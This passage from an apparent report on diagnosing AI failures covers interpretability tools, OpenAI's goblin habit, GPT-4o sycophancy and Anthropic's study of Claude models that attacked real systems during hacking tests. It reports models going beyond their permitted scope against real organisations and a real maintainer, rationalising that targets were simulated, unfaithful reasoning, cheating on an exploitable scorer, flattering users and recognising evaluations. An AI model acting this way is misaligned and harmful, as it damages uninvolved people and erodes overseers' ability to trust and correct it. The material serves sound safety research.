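The Karpathy test is the most useful of these for explaining the false answer. The researchers removed the suspected cause from the run that had failed, and the failure disappeared. The Comet investigators could not run a similar test on G-ALYP because its cabin had already burst.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model less willing to answer about Jordan, but it did not make the model decline. The researchers also generally had to change features by much more than their activation in the original runs, and the model's response to such large changes is weaker evidence of what the features did at their normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that they had found only part of the mechanism.

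In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had found a similar mechanism with a different tool. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features without replacing the model's neurons. They found features that detect whether a model recognises a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

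Ferrando and colleagues also found a clue to how the mechanism arose. They used autoencoders built for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the assistant version. Assistant training therefore probably reused an existing ability to recognise names. Haiku's tendency to guess also seems to come from pre-training, because without the conversation format it continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with pickleball. These findings do not identify the training examples that made Haiku too likely to answer about Karpathy.

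Attribution graphs can also help check a chain of thought. In one example, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have already got 4 as the answer. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to match them.

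### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model computed.

One reason is that the substitute is imperfect. In a test that left out tokens the original model predicted easily, the best substitute for a small research model matched the original's next token only 50% of the time. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku's substitute. The corrections added for each prompt compensate for these errors without explaining them. They appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features but have no identifiable cause. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost everything in the graph for that part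 of the prompt was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

The graphs also left out how attention selected earlier tokens. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to features near option B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

Someone must first train a substitute for the model. When the method works, a trained researcher can then often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. Outsiders can now make such graphs for some models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

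The low success rate matters most when a graph shows nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warned that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because their method could easily miss one.

### Describing activations in sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs much less interpretation by hand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbalizer receives the activations from a single layer at a single token and describes them in words. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to recover the activations.

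Training has two stages. In the first, another Claude model reads passages of text and describes what a language model would probably be using to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. Without this stage, the verbalizer produced nonsense. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activations. The reconstructor also keeps learning during this stage.

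The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

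The verbalizer could have learned a private code that only the reconstructor could decode. To test this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor used came from the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Why the descriptions contain inventions

The descriptions often include false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the text was a rhyme about a rabbit and the verbalizer reported a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in it.

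The reward depends on reconstruction, which a false statement can improve. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention, but the wrong name still pointed to the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the subject did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

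The reward may not be the main source of the inventions, because their rate stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning. The verbalizer is a language model and may fill gaps with plausible text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model, acting as judge, rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The most important claims, those about the model's reasoning, were neither rewarded nor penalised, because the judge could check claims only against the text.

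Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at several tokens and check their findings with another method. They also have to choose which tokens to examine. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so covering a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

Investigators may not need to train a new pair for every version of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of the tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between the activations of such models and those of the originals, and recovered the secret word for most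 of the models. Comparing versions this way could help an investigator find out what a round of training changed.

### Do these tools explain real failures?

The best example is an unplanted fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts of this fault, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

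The descriptions suggested that the model was treating minor details as signs of the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is much stronger evidence than the descriptions alone, and it points to a cause in training, which the Karpathy study did not find. A further test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the problem disappeared.

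The researchers also examined why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which this time included attention, supported this by showing that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's result when it wrote its reply. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

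Researchers can also edit these descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and with rounding in the model's arithmetic, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

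Investigators can also use these descriptions to check whether a model treats a re-run as a test, in which case it may not behave as it did in the incident. On a widely used set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they are better for comparing situations than for judging any one transcript.

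These cases show that the tools can suggest good explanations, but not how often they do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically. The researchers collected claims that something in a prompt had caused a particular behaviour, then edited the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed. The task was to predict the result, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved predictions for the two models in the main test or for a third model that reasons at length before answering. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting how each tool was used, without success.

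The descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Among the claims that turned out to be correct, the causal link was explicit in only 0.6% of cases with natural language autoencoders. The same kinds of tools do help uncover narrow behaviours that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In one such test, Anthropic's automated investigator found a hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and under 3% without one.

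Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in a test closer to the Karpathy case. They gave a small model 30 questions with the correct answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description which errors the mark had caused. Better autoencoder designs improved results on most of their other tests, but not on this one. Training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds did not help here either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Investigators can measure that directly if they can edit the prompt and rerun the model.

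## How OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a training reward

From late 2025, successive OpenAI models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward used in training. The company reached this conclusion mainly by counting words in the models' answers and training data, so investigators don't always need to read a model's activations to find out why it behaves oddly.

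### From one release to the next

In November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar with them. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

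The rise alone was weak evidence that the new model was responsible. Users' questions could have changed over the same weeks. The researcher had also chosen the words because they already seemed too common, and words chosen that way will include some that rose by chance. Chance became a poor explanation a few months later, when use of the words rose much further with GPT-5.4.

This time OpenAI broke the count down by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's tone. A personality called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT's output:

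(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The goblin mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, but they should have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up an internet fashion. This didn't explain why Nerdy produced so many. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which might have been enough to increase the mentions. People who chose Nerdy may also have asked more questions about fantasy games. Neither would easily explain why the mentions grew more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to adopt a personality.

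### The same task, with and without the word

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to go through the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. It separated the attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from attempts at the same task that did not, and compared their scores:

uplift = average score with either word − average score without

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

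This is the closest OpenAI came to a controlled comparison. It holds the task constant, so users' interests can't explain the difference. But the attempts could differ in other ways. An answer with a goblin was probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness.

That would still explain the habit. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. The two that mention goblins score 0.70 on average and the other eight score 0.60, so the overall average is 0.62. Because the two goblin attempts score above average, training would strengthen the goblins along with the rest of those attempts, whichever words earned the points. The distinction matters more for the fix, because a reward that favours playfulness in general could encourage another tic next.

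OpenAI could have checked this by adding a goblin to an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a language model inserts one suspected feature into an answer while preserving its meaning and quality. The researchers used the rewritten answers to make reward models less susceptible to such features. The goblin test would have needed only the stored answers and the reward, with no retraining.

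OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward were unaffected by the words and the datasets were independent, a positive uplift in 16 or more of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Comparing several rewards raises the odds of a striking result by luck, but luck is less likely here because the reward that stood out belonged to the personality that the usage data had already pointed to.

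### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblins appeared in responses from other personalities. The company therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblins went from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.05% to 0.2% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

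The parallel rise is only a correlation, because a second reward or a batch of training data could have favoured the words under every prompt and raised both rates. In actual use, the change was also less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures don't rule out transfer, because a personality's instructions can encourage or suppress playful language.

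OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model starts to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it is given. That training makes the model even more likely to mention goblins, and it can do so without the Nerdy prompt or the reward.

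This could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. When the company searched the model's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

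The continued rise in GPT-5.5 shows that the Nerdy prompt was not needed to produce the habit. The fine-tuning data is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples, establish that they came from Nerdy training, or compare them with the data for earlier models.

A later experiment gives some idea of how far such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers that mentioned goblins, each under one fixed system prompt, and then tested them under other prompts. One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A model trained under it mentioned goblins an average of 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others.

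The habit spread much further if the model had already learned it without any system prompt. These are the average results for three later training prompts:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the later prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

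These results make the feedback loop more plausible. Once reused examples had put goblins into a model's ordinary answers, further Nerdy training could have made goblins more common under every prompt. Without that first step, training under a distinctive prompt barely affected answers under other prompts.

The goblin experiments are only loosely comparable to ChatGPT because they used supervised fine-tuning and every training answer contained a goblin. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks with an exploitable scoring program. The model learned to cheat on about half the tasks, and it cheated about as often under other prompts, including one with an instruction not to cheat.

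### What retraining could have shown

After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, the creatures appeared less often in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. The drop showed how much the personality had been contributing to these mentions, but not how the model had acquired the habit. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

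PC Gamer objected that such an instruction doesn't fix the root cause. That is true of GPT-5.5, whose weights stayed the same. But for later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing the creature words. If the goblins disappear from later models, it will be unclear which change mattered more. De Havilland created the same difficulty when it designed the Comet 4 with both lower stress and fewer rivets around its windows.

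A better test would be to train the model again without the Nerdy reward and keep everything else the same. If goblins then stopped increasing in answers without the Nerdy prompt, the reward must have caused the increase there too; otherwise, there was another source. Another run could keep the reward but leave out the reused answers that contained creatures, to measure how much the feedback loop contributed. Ideally, researchers would train each version more than once, because chance also affects training.

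Repeating a large model's full training to investigate the goblins would be very expensive. OpenAI could have got a partial answer by using a smaller model or starting from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which researchers added an unwanted trait to a small part of a model's training data, then tried methods such as filtering and changing the reward. They judged each method by whether the trait fell to the level of a model trained on the original data.

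Even a successful retraining would not fully explain the goblins. Reinforcement learning can make a model use a word more often only if the model already uses it sometimes, and OpenAI did not establish where the first mentions of goblins came from. It also did not explain why a reward for being nerdy favoured them.

### Why goblins were easy to follow

OpenAI could use a simple text search to find "goblin" in any number of users' conversations, attempts made during training and fine-tuning examples. The word served as a marker through all these stages, much as a serial number led investigators from Flight 232's broken disk to its manufacturing records.

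It also helped that "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers. Even a modest habit of using it stands out, and most matches are likely to be examples of that habit. Counting uses of "frog" would have been much less useful because most of them were legitimate. No one had to judge an answer's quality to check whether it contained "goblin".

OpenAI had seen a similar failure years earlier, when a team accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that descriptions of wedding parties scored especially well, so the model steered every story it was given towards one. The symptom was obvious, and so was which reward the researchers should suspect.

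### When several changes share the blame

Flattery is harder to count than mentions of goblins, because an answer that agrees with the user may be correct, and someone has to judge whether the agreement is deserved. This was one of OpenAI's difficulties with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

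OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. They included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

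The company often tests such changes separately before combining them, which can miss a problem of this kind. Suppose training initially scores an honest answer 5 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference 3 points towards the flattering answer. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 2 points higher, but with both, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher. Removing either change would solve the problem, so calling just one of them the root cause would be arbitrary.

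The checks before launch did not catch the flattery either, and none tested for it specifically. OpenAI tried the model with a small number of users but judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial could share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so it could confirm that the update was responsible but not which part of it. Testing every combination of just the three named changes would take eight training runs. OpenAI described its explanation only as an "early assessment". Anthropic also did not find a single root cause when it searched Claude's training for the source of biased reasoning in a security incident.

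## How Anthropic re-ran Claude's attacks on real systems

The incident behind that search was one of four in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. A model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and the other models got into systems unrelated to the exercises.

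Anthropic had the full transcripts, the chain of thought and the weights, so it could establish fairly quickly what the models had done. It had a much harder time telling whether the models had understood that their targets were real, and its answer changed within six weeks.

### The July reading and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. The newest of the three models, an unreleased research model, had stopped by itself after recognising a real target. This fitted the hope that more advanced models behave better, although Anthropic warned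 that three incidents were too few to show it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by 31 August the company suspected the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July interpretation. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", the company wrote, when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify a course of action, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

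The July review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The transcripts had survived intact, but nobody had known which ones to read. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that few other developers could search on this scale, and that the January incident still went unnoticed until August.

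Anthropic used four methods to study the three July incidents. Researchers read the model's chain of thought, interrupted stored transcripts to ask it questions, examined its activations, and resampled transcripts. Resampling means restarting the model from a chosen point, often after editing something, and counting what it does over many runs. The first two methods rely on the model's own account, which had misled the company in July. Anthropic still trusts them most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The results of the other two depend more on how researchers set them up.

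### One piece of evidence at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the researchers took each result its tools had returned during the incident and showed it to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only 1% as signs of the real internet, attributed 72% to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

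The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But even among the results on which the original model took a position, it called fewer than 2% real.

The copies also lacked the original instructions, which had given the model good reason to expect a simulation. That expectation should have weakened as evidence accumulated. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts out thinking a simulation is 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and that each new result is twice as likely if the internet is real. After ten independent results the odds are about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After twenty, they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The results in the incident were not independent, because a good enough replica would produce all of them. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as "very elaborate",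 but it never systematically tested whether they were a simulation, even though its run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, at about action 70. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

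Long runs like this one exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the figure jumped back to about 40%. This might mean the accumulated text had been keeping the model's interpretation in place, but the figure fell after the first compaction, which is evidence against that explanation.

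The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. When the model estimated a chance of harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew that estimate and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic concluded that at least one of two contradictory answers could not be an honest report of the model's beliefs, but it did not find evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

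### Editing what the model saw

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its surroundings were simulated, then weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The researchers tested this by resampling from two points early in the transcript, after adding technical details that made the internet look either more real or more fake. In other tests they added plain statements. The main results were:

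| Change to Mythos 5's transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet is real, just before the model commits to its plan | Reasoning that admits the target may be real rises from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the test environment stay at about 45% |
| A line stating that the host is live on the public internet | No run uploads the package by the original route; 22% look for a simulated way to do it |
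| A reminder of which systems are in scope, as the last message | 90% of runs stop |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of runs stop |
| No reminder | No runs stop |

The added signs that the environment was real changed what the model said without clearly changing what it did. Signs that the internet was fake also had little effect on its actions. This is strong evidence against the July reading, at least for Mythos 5, because the model's stated belief and its behaviour could change independently.

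The model may have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue. In one re-run it wrote that it was looking at the real thing or "a very complete simulation", and that it would proceed either way. The line about the live host ruled out a simulation, which would explain why that line worked when the weaker signs did not. It would also explain why, in some runs, the model looked for another target that might still be simulated.

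The effect of the scope reminder fell from 90% to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity, then to 45% and 40%. Anthropic calls this influence of earlier activity "momentum" and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. Momentum also complicates every resampling experiment that starts partway through a transcript, because the model can see its earlier actions and may simply continue them.

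The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a similar conflict in a separate incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it targeted the maintainer of a real software project, who had no part in the test.

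Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from which the model resumed work after a compaction. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. With about four additions, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every re-run. It did not usually stop until the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A language model without internet access simulated the results of the attacking model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

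Placement may explain why 16 additions failed at AISI when a single line worked at Anthropic. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received, whereas AISI's additions were spread through a long summary of earlier work. That would fit the fading effect of the scope reminder, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

AISI's researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes should have favored each conclusion some of the time, so this is good evidence of bias.

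### What the activations added

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubts it had not written down. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. The autoencoder's descriptions contained a "this is real" signal at 44 of them, or 19%. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text mentioned or questioned reality, since the autoencoder might have been repeating the text. With the template lens, they found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation and 8.2% in similar sentences chosen for comparison.

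These signals may not mean that the model believed the environment was real. The autoencoder sometimes invents details. One description referred to "a real Stripe Checkout page", but the activations may have represented only a genuine-looking payment page, which the model could still have thought was part of an exercise. Anthropic also gives no rate for the "real" signal in a transcript where the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how surprising 19% is.

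The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these, or 4%, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. The company considers the interpretability results inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The resampling experiments are better evidence of a conflict, because they don't depend on interpreting activations.

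### The decision to stop that rarely recurred

The research model whose behavior had encouraged Anthropic in July had considered more seriously whether its environment was real. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It then used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. As with Mythos 5, they showed the evidence to separate copies of the model one piece at a time. The copies judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

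Much later, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. The researchers resampled from that moment and let each run continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped attacking in only 5.5% of the runs. Its original decision to stop, which had looked like a sign of progress in July, was therefore unusual for that model at that point.

The figure doesn't tell us how long the model would have gone on. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance of stopping within n such periods would be

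1 − 0.945ⁿ

which reaches a half after about 120 actions. But if a run that continued once was likely to continue every time, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The researchers then tested what the decision to stop depended on. When they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped in every run when that opening said the situation was real, in 14% of runs when it was neutral, and in none when it said the situation was a simulation. So unlike Mythos 5 in the earlier experiment, this model did respond to evidence about whether the situation was real, but it stopped reliably only when the researchers put that conclusion into its reasoning.

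In another set of re-runs, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It did so every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The January incident also supports the idea that being unable to stop contributed to the attacks. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The July diagnosis was therefore partly right, because faults in the tests helped cause the attacks.

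When questioned, the research model at least partly admitted its bias in every answer. The researchers had described the bias before asking about it, which weakens this evidence because a model may agree out of politeness. But the question did not always produce agreement, as Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers about its own transcript.

The autoencoder evidence is weak here too. In 210 answers, the model said it would not proceed against a real target but continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The researchers found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic does not say how many answers the second group contained. If there were only 15, the same underlying rate would produce no such signs about half the time.

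### A target known to be real

Opus 4.7's attacks had a different explanation. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. In the run researchers studied most closely, the model described the website and its users as real in its chain of thought. When researchers interrupted this run with questions, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. It usually assumed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company.

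The researchers therefore edited the evidence that the system was real separately from the evidence about permission. In unmodified re-runs, the model interacted with the real system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing an established business left the rate almost unchanged, at about 67%. A notice on the system saying access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved reading rather than changing anything. A firmer prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

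Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real, so warning it of this would have been useless. The model needed to question whether it had permission, but did so in only 1.5% of re-runs. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always acknowledged that it had none.

### Whether newer models would do the same

Anthropic replayed the transcripts with two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, starting just before the harmful actions. On the next turn of the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead on the research model's transcript. These replays are a limited guide because the newer models were continuing another model's work and might never have reached the same situation themselves.

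For a fairer test, the researchers built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and had each model start from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an exception, but the newer models that improved on it still did worse than the two older ones. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high, because the program running the exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

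A more basic problem with a simulated exercise is that the models were right to call their surroundings simulated, whereas in the incidents they were wrong. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. Some of those conclusions may have been biased, while others may have been reasonable inferences from an unconvincing simulation.

A model may also behave well because it recognises that researchers are testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios of their own, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of this kind in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The researchers could not say how much of the difference came from better conduct and how much from recognising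 the test.

### Looking for the cause in training

OpenAI could trace its models' mentions of goblins through training by searching for the word. Biased reasoning has no such marker, so Anthropic used language models to detect and grade it.

Anthropic first ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and scored the results from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. But most of the older models did worse than Mythos 5, averaging between 4.5 and 6, so the test doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more willing to attack than its predecessors. Either the test didn't detect what was unusual about Mythos 5's reasoning, or something other than biased reasoning made the difference.

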